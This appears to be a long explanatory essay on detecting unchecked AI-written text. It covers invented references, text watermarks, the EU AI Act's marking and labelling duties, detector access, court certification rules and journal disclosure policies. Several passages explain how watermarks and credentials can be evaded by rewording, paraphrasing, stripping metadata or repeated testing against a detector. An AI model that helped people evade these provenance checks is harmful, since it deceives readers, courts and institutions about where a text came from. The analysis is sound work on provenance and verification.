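A watermark depends on particular words and residue on particular characters, so editing can remove them. An invented reference survives rewording because the work it names does not exist. Suppose the bridge report cites a 2021 article on fatigue cracking that nobody wrote. A proofreader may italicize the journal's name, a second editor may convert the list to another citation style, and a chatbot may translate the report into French. The reference would still name an article that does not exist, even if someone also changed a word in the title.

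Residue such as ChatGPT's citation codes is much easier to find than invented references. The codes share a few fixed strings, so one search for each string finds every copy in a document of any length. Invented references have no string in common, so someone has to look up each cited work. For the MAHA report that meant checking 522 citations, whereas the administration removed the visible codes within a day.

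Journals provide the best measurement of how well a trace survives real human handling. Zhao and colleagues followed invented references from preprint to publication, and an estimated 85.3 per cent survived handling by authors, reviewers, editors and often typesetters. The figure doesn't show how much of the wording those people changed.

Editing can also introduce invented references, as may have happened with Deloitte's report, or make a correct one wrong. Any check made before the final change to the reference list therefore has to be repeated.

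An invented reference can also disappear without anyone checking it. An author may cut the paragraph that cites it to meet a word limit, or delete the whole bibliography because a newsletter doesn't print one. Someone who discovers that a source can't be found may replace it with the first real article that has a similar title, without opening it. Every reference then leads to a real work, and a reader has to read the new article to find out whether it supports the claim.

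## What do marking laws require, and do they reach unreviewed text?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires companies that supply AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in the text those systems generate. It also requires some publishers to tell readers that an AI generated or altered a text. Only the publishers' duty depends on whether a person reviewed the text.

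### The mark and the label

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which duties fall on providers and which fall on deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that drafts articles with ChatGPT is a deployer.

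Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and to make sure the content is detectable as AI-generated or altered. One exception covers systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

Companies can mark more than the law requires. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) points out that the Commission gives grammar correction as its example of standard editing, yet Anthropic applies its watermark to everything a supported model writes. The difference is small in practice because a lightly corrected text carries very little of the watermark.

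Under Article 50(4), deployers that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if an AI generated or altered it. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions must be met, so deployers must still disclose if nobody takes responsibility for a carefully reviewed text, or if the named editor never looked at it.

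| AI-generated text | Must the provider mark it? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article on public health that an editor reviewed and takes responsibility for | Yes | No |
| The same article without any review | Yes | Yes |
| Novel or ordinary marketing copy without any review | Yes | No |

The provider has the same duty for all three texts, so an examiner cannot tell from the health article's watermark whether the editor read the article.

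Both duties began on 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Nobody has to go back and mark or label content that was already available before 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A missing mark or label is therefore no evidence about a report from 2025. A missing mark is also only weak evidence about a report from autumn 2026, because systems already on the market in August had until December to comply.

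### Which texts need a label

Under the guidelines, a text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the subjects that the Commission treats as matters of public interest include politics, public services, the justice system, public health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as economic, scientific and cultural developments that are open to public debate.

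A student's essay falls outside the rule if only the examiners read it. A court filing probably does too, even if the public can later read it, because a lawyer writes it to persuade a judge. The council's report on the closed bridge would probably fall under the rule once the council put it on its website.

A research paper on a debated scientific question could also fall under the rule, but the journal might not be responsible for labelling it. Under the guidelines, someone who only distributes content that others made with AI is not a deployer, so the duty would then belong to the author or the author's university. If the journal's editors reviewed the paper and the journal took editorial responsibility, the paper might need no label. But peer review often misses invented references, so it may not meet the Commission's definition of human review, which requires at least fact-checking.

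Commissioned reports raise a similar problem. In one of the Commission's examples, a company that orders an advertisement is not a deployer because it leaves all decisions about AI to the agency. By the same reasoning, a ministry that published a consultancy's report might have no duty to label it. If Deloitte had written its welfare report for a European government, Deloitte would probably have been the deployer.

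### What a label says about review

The label is the only designed signal here that depends by law on whether the text was reviewed. It works only if publishers admit they skipped the review.

Suppose publishers release 1,000 AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, and nobody reviewed 200 of them. Half of the 200 have a label, as the law requires. Publishers also label 80 of the 800 reviewed texts, because they want readers to know about the AI. These numbers are invented, but they show how the label would work:

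- Of the 180 labelled texts, 100 went unreviewed, or about 56 per cent.
- Of the 820 unlabelled texts, another 100 went unreviewed, or about 12 per cent.

A label is five times as common on the unreviewed texts as on the reviewed ones, so it is useful evidence that a text went unreviewed. But half of the unreviewed texts have no label, and those are more likely to come from a publisher with something to hide. Some labels could also be missing by honest mistake, for example because an editor believed that skimming an article for grammar counts as a review, although the Commission says it does not.

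Readers may not realise that the label has anything to do with review. The Commission's free icons are marked "AI generated" or "AI modified", with no mention of review. A reader would have to know about the exception in Article 50(4) to suspect that nobody reviewed the text.

A publisher probably can't rely on the provider's watermark instead of a label, because readers can't see the watermark. The guidelines say this only about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, but Barnes & Thornburg expects the same principle to apply to text.

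### What records of review publishers must keep

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have assessed it as adequate. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that it does.

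The first section is for providers and the second for deployers. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the first and 219 the second, according to the European Commission (2026). There were 266 signatories in total, so 56 must have signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section, but the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not. The signatories of the deployers' section include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and several news sites.

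Media companies that already follow editorial standards can use their existing procedures to qualify for the review exception. Other signatories need a written policy that names the person or organisation with editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for reviewing texts before publication. They must also publish contact details for that person or organisation.

The Code says that publishers don't have to document "individual instances of human review". A regulator who asked about a suspicious article could therefore receive a good policy and a name, but no record that anyone opened the article's sources. Publishers may record more, and Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to document their reviews because an informal review is hard to rely on if anyone asks about it later.

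A review record for each text would be much better evidence than a policy. It could simply list the claims and sources the reviewer checked, with the reviewer's name and the date. A dishonest publisher could invent the list, but that would be riskier than omitting a label, because an investigator can question the named reviewer and check the listed sources.

### What the Code asks of text marks

Under the Code, providers normally need both signed metadata, such as a content credential, and a watermark in the wording for text inside a Word document, PDF or web page. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark, although the Code expects that threshold to fall as the methods improve.

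Providers may also keep a searchable log of what their systems write, but a log alone does not meet the requirements.

The marks must have low error rates and survive ordinary changes, as far as this is technically feasible. The Code counts swapped words, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back as ordinary changes. OpenAI's detector missed most watermarked passages after heavy word changes, so compliance depends heavily on what regulators accept as feasible.

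The Code also sets no maximum false positive rate. Providers must test their detectors on a variety of texts, including some without their mark, but the Code doesn't specify which kinds to use. A company could presumably comply without measuring how often its detector flags unmarked court opinions, a kind of text that one detector often wrongly flagged in Dao and colleagues' tests.

Providers must give anyone who runs a text through a detector a signed copy of the result on request, with a hash of the text, the time and the identity of the detector. This could help in a dispute, because the other side can confirm which text was tested. Providers must also delete the text straight after the test, which matters for confidential filings and unpublished papers.

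### The Commission's study of text marking

The European Commission also commissioned a study of techniques for marking and detecting AI text. Giovanni Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, completed it in January 2026. He judged the available methods against five requirements drawn from Article 50. His conclusions are not necessarily the Commission's.

| Requirement | What it means in the study | Verdict |
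|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The method can tell AI text from human text | Promising, but improvement would be desirable |
| Robustness | The method is mature and the mark survives editing | Possible, but marks that survive editing are open to misuse |
| Reliability | The method works consistently and the mark is hard to forge | Possible, but marks that are hard to forge are easy to remove |
| Accessibility | People can run the test and understand the result | Every method can achieve this |
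| Interoperability | One detection system can work for all providers | No method can achieve this unless providers and regulators agree on one |

Puccetti found that the methods came close to meeting each requirement separately, but no method met them all. The main conflict is between robustness and reliability. Suppose a chatbot writes "the bridge is safe" in a long report, and somebody changes it to "the bridge is not safe". The watermark survives, so the false sentence now seems to come from the chatbot. A signed credential would expose the change, but the person can delete the credential. Using both marks helps but does not solve this problem, because somebody can remove the credential and then edit the watermarked text.

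None of the five requirements concerns human review. Puccetti comes closer in one suggestion for education, that schools could use self-contained AI systems whose logs let tutors see how a student used the AI. A log might show that a student asked for a source and then questioned it, but it would miss any check made outside the chat.

### Who can use the detectors

The Code requires free access to detectors, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use in some cases. But it lets companies limit access to watermark detectors for free-form text, because the results can be misleading. They must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, and the Code names these groups:

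- regulators and law enforcement;
- media organisations and fact-checkers;
- trusted flaggers, which are organisations that report illegal content to online platforms;
- independent researchers, and educational and research organisations;
- civil society organisations.

Anthropic follows a similar list. Its watermark detector was still in private preview in December 2026, and organisations had to apply to use it. Some businesses that need to check their own Claude output can also get access, and Anthropic plans to open the detector to more users over time.

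OpenAI's text detector is not public either. As a signatory, OpenAI has committed to giving the same kinds of experts access to it. Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a public OpenAI verification tool, but in connection with C2PA credentials and SynthID watermarks. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI used those marks for images and audio.

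The Code's list includes universities but does not mention courts or academic journals, though some journals might qualify as media or research organisations. A ministry that wanted to test a consultant's report would not clearly qualify, since it is not a regulator. The list is not exhaustive, so a company could still accept an application from a court or ministry.

Individuals are in a weaker position. A university could test a student's essay for a Claude watermark, but the student would have no obvious way to run the same test or check it for errors. When Anthropic announced its watermark, the investor Bill Gurley similarly objected that if only the company could read the mark, it would be "judge, jury, and prosecutor". Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, complains more generally that most people who see marked content don't have access to the detectors.

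One argument for some restriction is that, with unlimited tests, a person hiding their use of AI could keep changing words until the detector found nothing. The Code allows the restriction only until more reliable detectors for free-form text become standard.

An examiner also has to know which company to ask, because each detector finds only its own company's watermark. Signatories must make this easier by 2 February 2027, for example by building a shared detection service or adding a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use.

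Trained detectors remain optional. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the Code describes them as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect in the same week as the European rules. It requires large AI providers to support disclosure of AI-generated images, video and audio, but Barnes & Thornburg confirms that it does not cover text. The firm adds that the United States has no general federal duty to disclose that ordinary content is AI-generated, though false or misleading text can still break consumer protection law.

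China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, cover text. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI output and hidden labels in file metadata. People who post AI-generated content online must also declare it. A provider can supply output without the visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep records for at least six months. Unlike Article 50(4), the Chinese rules have no exception for text that a person has reviewed, so a Chinese label does not suggest that the text went unreviewed.

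## Should an institution expect unverified AI text to give itself away?

In Europe, providers must now mark AI text whether or not anyone reviews it, so an institution that finds a mark still has to estimate how likely it is that nobody checked the document. That likelihood depends on how often the mark appears in checked and unchecked text, and on how common unchecked text is. Reliable figures are lacking, but an example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works.

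### A thousand reports

Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 reports in a year. People wrote 700 of them without AI. An AI wrote the other 300, of which a responsible person checked 240 and nobody checked 60. The ministry runs every report through two tests:

- A watermark test flags 90 per cent of the unchecked AI reports, 50 per cent of the checked ones and 1 per cent of the human ones. The gap between the first two figures assumes that people who check a text also tend to reword it.
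- An invented-reference test flags 40 per cent of the unchecked AI reports, 2 per cent of the checked ones and 1 per cent of the human ones.

| Test | Unchecked AI reports flagged | Checked AI reports flagged | Human reports flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are unchecked AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 54 | 120 | 7 | 181 | 30% |
| Invented reference | 24 | about 5 | 7 | about 36 | 67% |

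Before any test, a report picked at random has a 6 per cent chance of being unchecked AI text. Finding a watermark raises the chance to 30 per cent, so a ministry that accused the author of every flagged report would be wrong seven times in ten. Finding an invented reference raises the chance to 67 per cent, but the reference test misses 36 of the 60 unchecked reports.

Only 6 of the 819 reports without a watermark are unchecked AI text, so a report without one looks fairly safe here. This assumes that nearly all unchecked AI text has a watermark the test can find. A clean reference check lowers the chance that a report is unchecked AI text only from 6 to 3.7 per cent.

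The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Watermark flags that are unchecked AI text | Unchecked reports the watermark test misses | Reference flags that are unchecked AI text | Unchecked reports the reference test misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6 of 60 | 67% | 36 of 60 |
| People who check leave the wording alone, so the watermark test flags 90% of checked AI reports too | 19% | 6 of 60 | 67% | 36 of 60 |
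| The watermark test flags 20% of human reports | 17% | 6 of 60 | 67% | 36 of 60 |
| Authors who skip the check hide their AI use, so the watermark test flags only 30% of their reports | 12% | 42 of 60 | 67% | 36 of 60 |
| Better models leave an invented reference in only 10% of unchecked AI reports | 30% | 6 of 60 | 34% | 54 of 60 |
| Unchecked AI reports are common (180 unchecked, 120 checked) | 71% | 18 of 180 | 88% | 108 of 180 |
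| Unchecked AI reports are rare (10 unchecked, 290 checked) | 6% | 1 of 10 | 24% | 6 of 10 |

If checking doesn't change the wording, 19 per cent of the reports the watermark test flags are unchecked AI text. That is almost the same as the 20 per cent of all AI reports that went unchecked, so the test detects AI text but doesn't show whether anyone checked it. The 20 per cent false positive rate is about what Dao and colleagues measured for one detector on court opinions.

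The reference test finds fewer of the unchecked reports as models improve, although just as many authors are skipping the check.

As the last two rows show, the same watermark hit could be fairly strong evidence that text went unverified in an office where most people send AI text without checking it, but nearly worthless in one where almost everybody checks.

### Why scandals are a poor guide

Most well-known examples of unchecked AI text contain an obvious trace, such as the nonexistent studies cited in the MAHA report or the fictitious cases in court briefs. The public heard about these examples because somebody found the trace, so they don't show that unchecked text usually contains one.

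In the example, the reference test exposes 24 unchecked reports. A journalist who looked back at the year's scandals would find an invented reference in every one. That would still be true if only 4 per cent of unchecked reports had an invented reference, though there would be just two or three scandals. Because of this selection effect, known cases can't show how often unchecked text leaves a trace.

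Collections of court cases have the same limitation. According to Robert, Charlotin's database tracks legal decisions, so a filing gets in only after somebody has noticed a problem and a court has ruled on it. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British collection that reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

AI use itself is far more common. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed this year in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. Many of the people who filed them may have checked the text carefully. But the figure suggests that the known cases come from a very large number of AI-assisted filings that courts know little about.

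The selection effect also makes trends hard to interpret. Henderson (*10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, 2026) reports that Charlotin attributes this year's fall in cases to both greater awareness of the problem and better models. Of the two, only greater awareness would mean that more lawyers are checking, and the number of cases alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

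To measure how often unchecked text leaves a trace, researchers would have to start with texts they knew were unchecked. For example, they could ask authors in an anonymous survey which sources they had opened, then look for traces in those authors' documents.

### Are the signals worth having anyway?

One side of the debate thinks it should, because someone who won't open ten sources to check them is unlikely to run the text through a paraphrasing program or clean the file's metadata. Watermarks, credentials, leftover codes and reference checks each catch some texts that the others miss, and most of these tests take seconds.

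The results can also help an institution choose which reports to examine. If the ministry has time to examine 36, it will find about two unchecked ones by picking at random, about 11 by picking from the watermark flags, and 24 by examining the reports that the reference test flagged. If the two tests err independently within each group, about 24 reports will fail both, and 90 per cent of those will be unchecked AI text.

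The opposing argument is that marks mostly catch honest people. In the example, 120 of the 181 watermark flags are on reports that somebody checked. People who want to conceal their AI use can rewrite the text or choose a model without a watermark, and they increasingly know they need to. In August, *Claude Leaves a Mark* (McClafferty, 2026) alerted lawyers to Claude's watermark.

Penalties for watermarked text would also create a bad incentive. Authors could avoid suspicion by rewording a draft, but checking it against its sources would leave the watermark in place. Authors with limited time would therefore do more rewording and perhaps less checking.

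Signals that are easy to check seem worth having if a positive result only prompts somebody to open the document's sources, because a false alarm then takes up an hour or two. The objections are much stronger if a positive result leads straight to an accusation. But if the document has references, the institution could skip the watermark test and look them up.

### Testing the check itself

Software can look up every reference when a document arrives. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project for comparing AI-generated legal work with court records. A person still has to review what the software flags, because audits of published papers found that most flagged references were real. Hicks also warns of arguments that subtly hurt the client, which a search for case names will not find.

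A court could also require filings to include hyperlinks to the authorities they cite. The filer would then at least have to find a page for each case, and the judge could open it with one click.

Testing whether a source supports a claim takes more work, but an examiner can do it by sampling. Suppose a report makes 100 factual claims and its sources fail to support ten of them. An examiner who picks ten claims at random and reads the sources has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one unsupported claim. With 20 claims, the chance is about 90 per cent. If only two of the 100 claims are unsupported, the chance with 20 claims falls to about 36 per cent.

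If several claims in a report cite sources about something else entirely, that is good evidence that nobody checked the claims against the sources, though a single unsupported claim may be an honest misreading. This is true whether a person or an AI wrote the report, and even when every reference is real.

An examiner can also ask for drafts, chat histories and review notes. American prosecutors have new guidance of this kind for companies under investigation. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that on 3 December Attorney General Todd Blanche told them to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of how people used AI and what the system did. Under the guidance, prosecutors should also ask whether the company had reasonable grounds for choosing zero data retention, where the AI provider doesn't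 store prompts and answers. The guidance creates no new legal duties and doesn't prescribe how companies should keep records.

Missing records are harder to interpret than contradictory ones. A company may have chosen not to retain data to protect its clients' privacy, and a careful reviewer may have worked on paper. A missing review log is strong evidence only if someone had a duty to keep one.

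Even a genuine approval can be out of date if somebody edits the text afterwards. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a person approves before an edit changes its meaning. The evidence and the approval still refer to the old version, so the claim looks better supported than it is.

Their remedy is a verification record tied to one exact version. Before publication, the version must pass six checks:

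- the evidence for its claims;
- the analysis and the files behind them;
- the disclosure of what the authors did and didn't measure;
- a person's authorisation of this version;
- the match between the authorised text and what readers will see;
- the record of later changes in its status, such as corrections.

Each check ends in a pass, a specific failure or a finding that the point can't be verified, and the text can be published only if it passes every check. The permit covers one act of publication, so a version with a different meaning needs a new permit. If a chatbot damaged Deloitte's citations after a person had reviewed them, a rule like this would have required a new approval.

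Tiltack and colleagues tested the logic with ten computer models, which covered 110,764 safe states. They also tried 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups, and the problem showed up in the models each time. The researchers have not yet tested the scheme in the field, such as at a working journal or newsroom.

A verification record also can't make a bad review good. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which an automated checker accepted 291 of 302 answers that were labelled as unsupported. A more direct comparison with the evidence accepted only 41 of them, but it also accepted fewer of the supported answers. If an institution published approvals from a checker like the first one, they would be mostly worthless, however precisely it recorded them.

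### How well disclosure rules work

Many institutions instead ask authors to declare their use of AI. In a study of 5,114 journals, He and Bu found that about 70 per cent had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

The share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to only 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that by then about 40 papers had statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

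That ratio doesn't mean that 39 of every 40 authors broke a rule, because some of their journals had no policy. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, so they would have missed statements made only in a cover letter or submission form. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have much effect.

Authors disclose far more often in some parts of computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found policies at 35 of 65 leading conferences and examined papers from two. ICLR 2026 encouraged authors to describe their AI use in a separate section, and 64 per cent of submissions included one. EMNLP 2025 let authors disclose in the paper or in a checklist, and 40 per cent of accepted papers had a disclosure. Giving authors an obvious place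 for a disclosure probably helps, though computer scientists may also be more open about AI than other researchers.

The disclosures contain little information about checking. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 researchers, and 71 per cent expected a disclosure to include a statement accepting responsibility. Only 23 per cent of the ICLR disclosures and 2 per cent of the EMNLP disclosures included one. Most disclosures mentioned using AI to polish the text, which the surveyed researchers thought rarely needed disclosing.

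One detailed statement, in which the authors take full responsibility for the content, appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. Shared authorship did not explain the copies. The statement may be true of many of those papers, but a reader can't learn from it what any particular team did. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest a template in which authors report how they reviewed the AI's work, for instance whether two of them tested the code. Authors could copy those details too, but an editor could then ask which two people ran the tests.

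People may fill in long checklists without much care. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the forms that EMNLP 2025 authors filled in about their research practice. When main-track authors answered "no" to a question that required an explanation, 44.9 per cent of the explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. Word count is a crude measure of care, though, because a short answer can be adequate.

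The contradictions are more revealing. In 15.5 per cent of the main-track forms, the authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it. For example, they said they had used no datasets or similar materials, then said they had documented them. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 6 per cent of all checklists. The form isn't about fact-checking, but people who fill in 23 boxes this carelessly could also tick one that says "I have verified the references" without having checked them.

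### What courts ask filers to certify

Courts can penalize false statements, so the sign-offs they require are more than a formality. Their recent rules differ mainly in whether filers must also disclose AI use.

Florida took the simplest approach. Since 15 June, under an amendment in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI, and it covers people without lawyers. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The court also barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, which had varied from court to court.

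New York's new rule likewise requires no special disclosure but makes lawyers fully responsible for verifying AI content, according to Phillips Lytle's *New York Judges Get Fresh Guidance on AI-Generated Errors in Court Papers* (2026). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that filers in Connecticut must independently verify citations, authorities and evidence that an AI produced, and could lose their case if they don't.

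The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, published its rule on 20 November 2026. Henderson reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human verified every cited authority and quotation. If they break the rule, the judges can strike the document, treat the affected argument as waived or dismiss the appeal. The court's *FRAP and Local Rules* page lists 1 January 2027 as the effective date of its new local rules.

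When the court proposed the rule in September, it was set to become the first of the 13 federal appeals courts with a separate AI requirement, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи, створені за допомогою ШІ* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered such a requirement in 2024 but decided against it. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, that court reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse.

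Courts also differ on who must do the checking. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026) requires verification by "a person responsible for the document". One federal judge's order in Colorado, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, allows review by the filer "or another human", but requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate on whether they used AI. It also requires people to review AI-drafted language for accuracy even if somebody later edited it.

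Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports on a proposal by the Civil Justice Council in England. Most documents would need no AI declaration if they named the lawyer who took professional responsibility, but for trial witness statements, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI. That makes sense because a witness statement should be the witness's own account, so the source of the words matters even if every fact is right.

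Critics think special AI rules add nothing. In *Rule 11 Is enough*, an opinion piece in Law Week Colorado, a lawyer compares an AI draft with one from a junior colleague, since the lawyer who signs either is answerable under Rule 11, the federal rule on signing court papers. An article in the National Law Review makes a similar point, saying that at least 300 judges have adopted AI orders, yet filings with invented material increased dramatically over two years.

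The increase doesn't show that the orders failed, because AI use also grew. A fair test would compare similar courts with and without an order, as He and Bu did for journals. The critics are probably right that a careful lawyer gains nothing from a second promise. The new rules may help more with people who represent themselves, because they may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

A certificate doesn't show that the signer checked anything, since a person who skipped the work can sign it too. It becomes useful later, if a cited case turns out not to exist, because the judge can then compare the certificate with the facts without having to prove that an AI wrote the filing.

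### What each institution can fairly infer

**Courts.** If a filing cites an invented case, the judge can infer that the signer did not look up that citation in its final form, and has good reason to look up the rest. A watermark shows little about whether anyone checked the text, though a hit from a detector that is reliable on legal documents might contradict a certificate that nobody used AI. Even if every cited case exists, the lawyer may not have read them.

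Journal editors can draw the same conclusion about a reference that matches no real work, after ruling out indexing errors and changed titles. They can then ask the authors for a copy of the source. A watermark or high detector score may raise a question about disclosure, but many authors use AI only to polish their English. A paper with no trace or disclosure of AI use could still be unchecked AI text. Peer review does little to rule this out, since reviewers often miss invented references.

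Some university courses ban AI outright, and Hicks mentions that Berkeley Law now bars it for most coursework. In these courses, a reliable watermark hit is evidence that the student broke the rule, though the student should have a chance to explain it. Where a course allows AI, a hit doesn't show that the student skipped the reading. A tutor can learn more by choosing three sources from the essay and asking the student to summarize them. Failing to detect a watermark doesn't prove the work is honest either, because the student may have used a model that doesn't mark its text.

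When a public body finds a chatbot's leftover remark or an invented source in a report, this shows that part of the report went unread or unchecked and justifies a full review before anyone relies on the findings. A report without such traces still needs a sample of its claims checked against their sources.

A ministry that commissions a report could also write the contract to require the consultant to keep a record of which sources a named reviewer opened, which claims the reviewer compared with them, and which version the reviewer approved. If the consultant can't produce that record, the ministry has good evidence that the required check didn't happen, whichever tools the consultant used.
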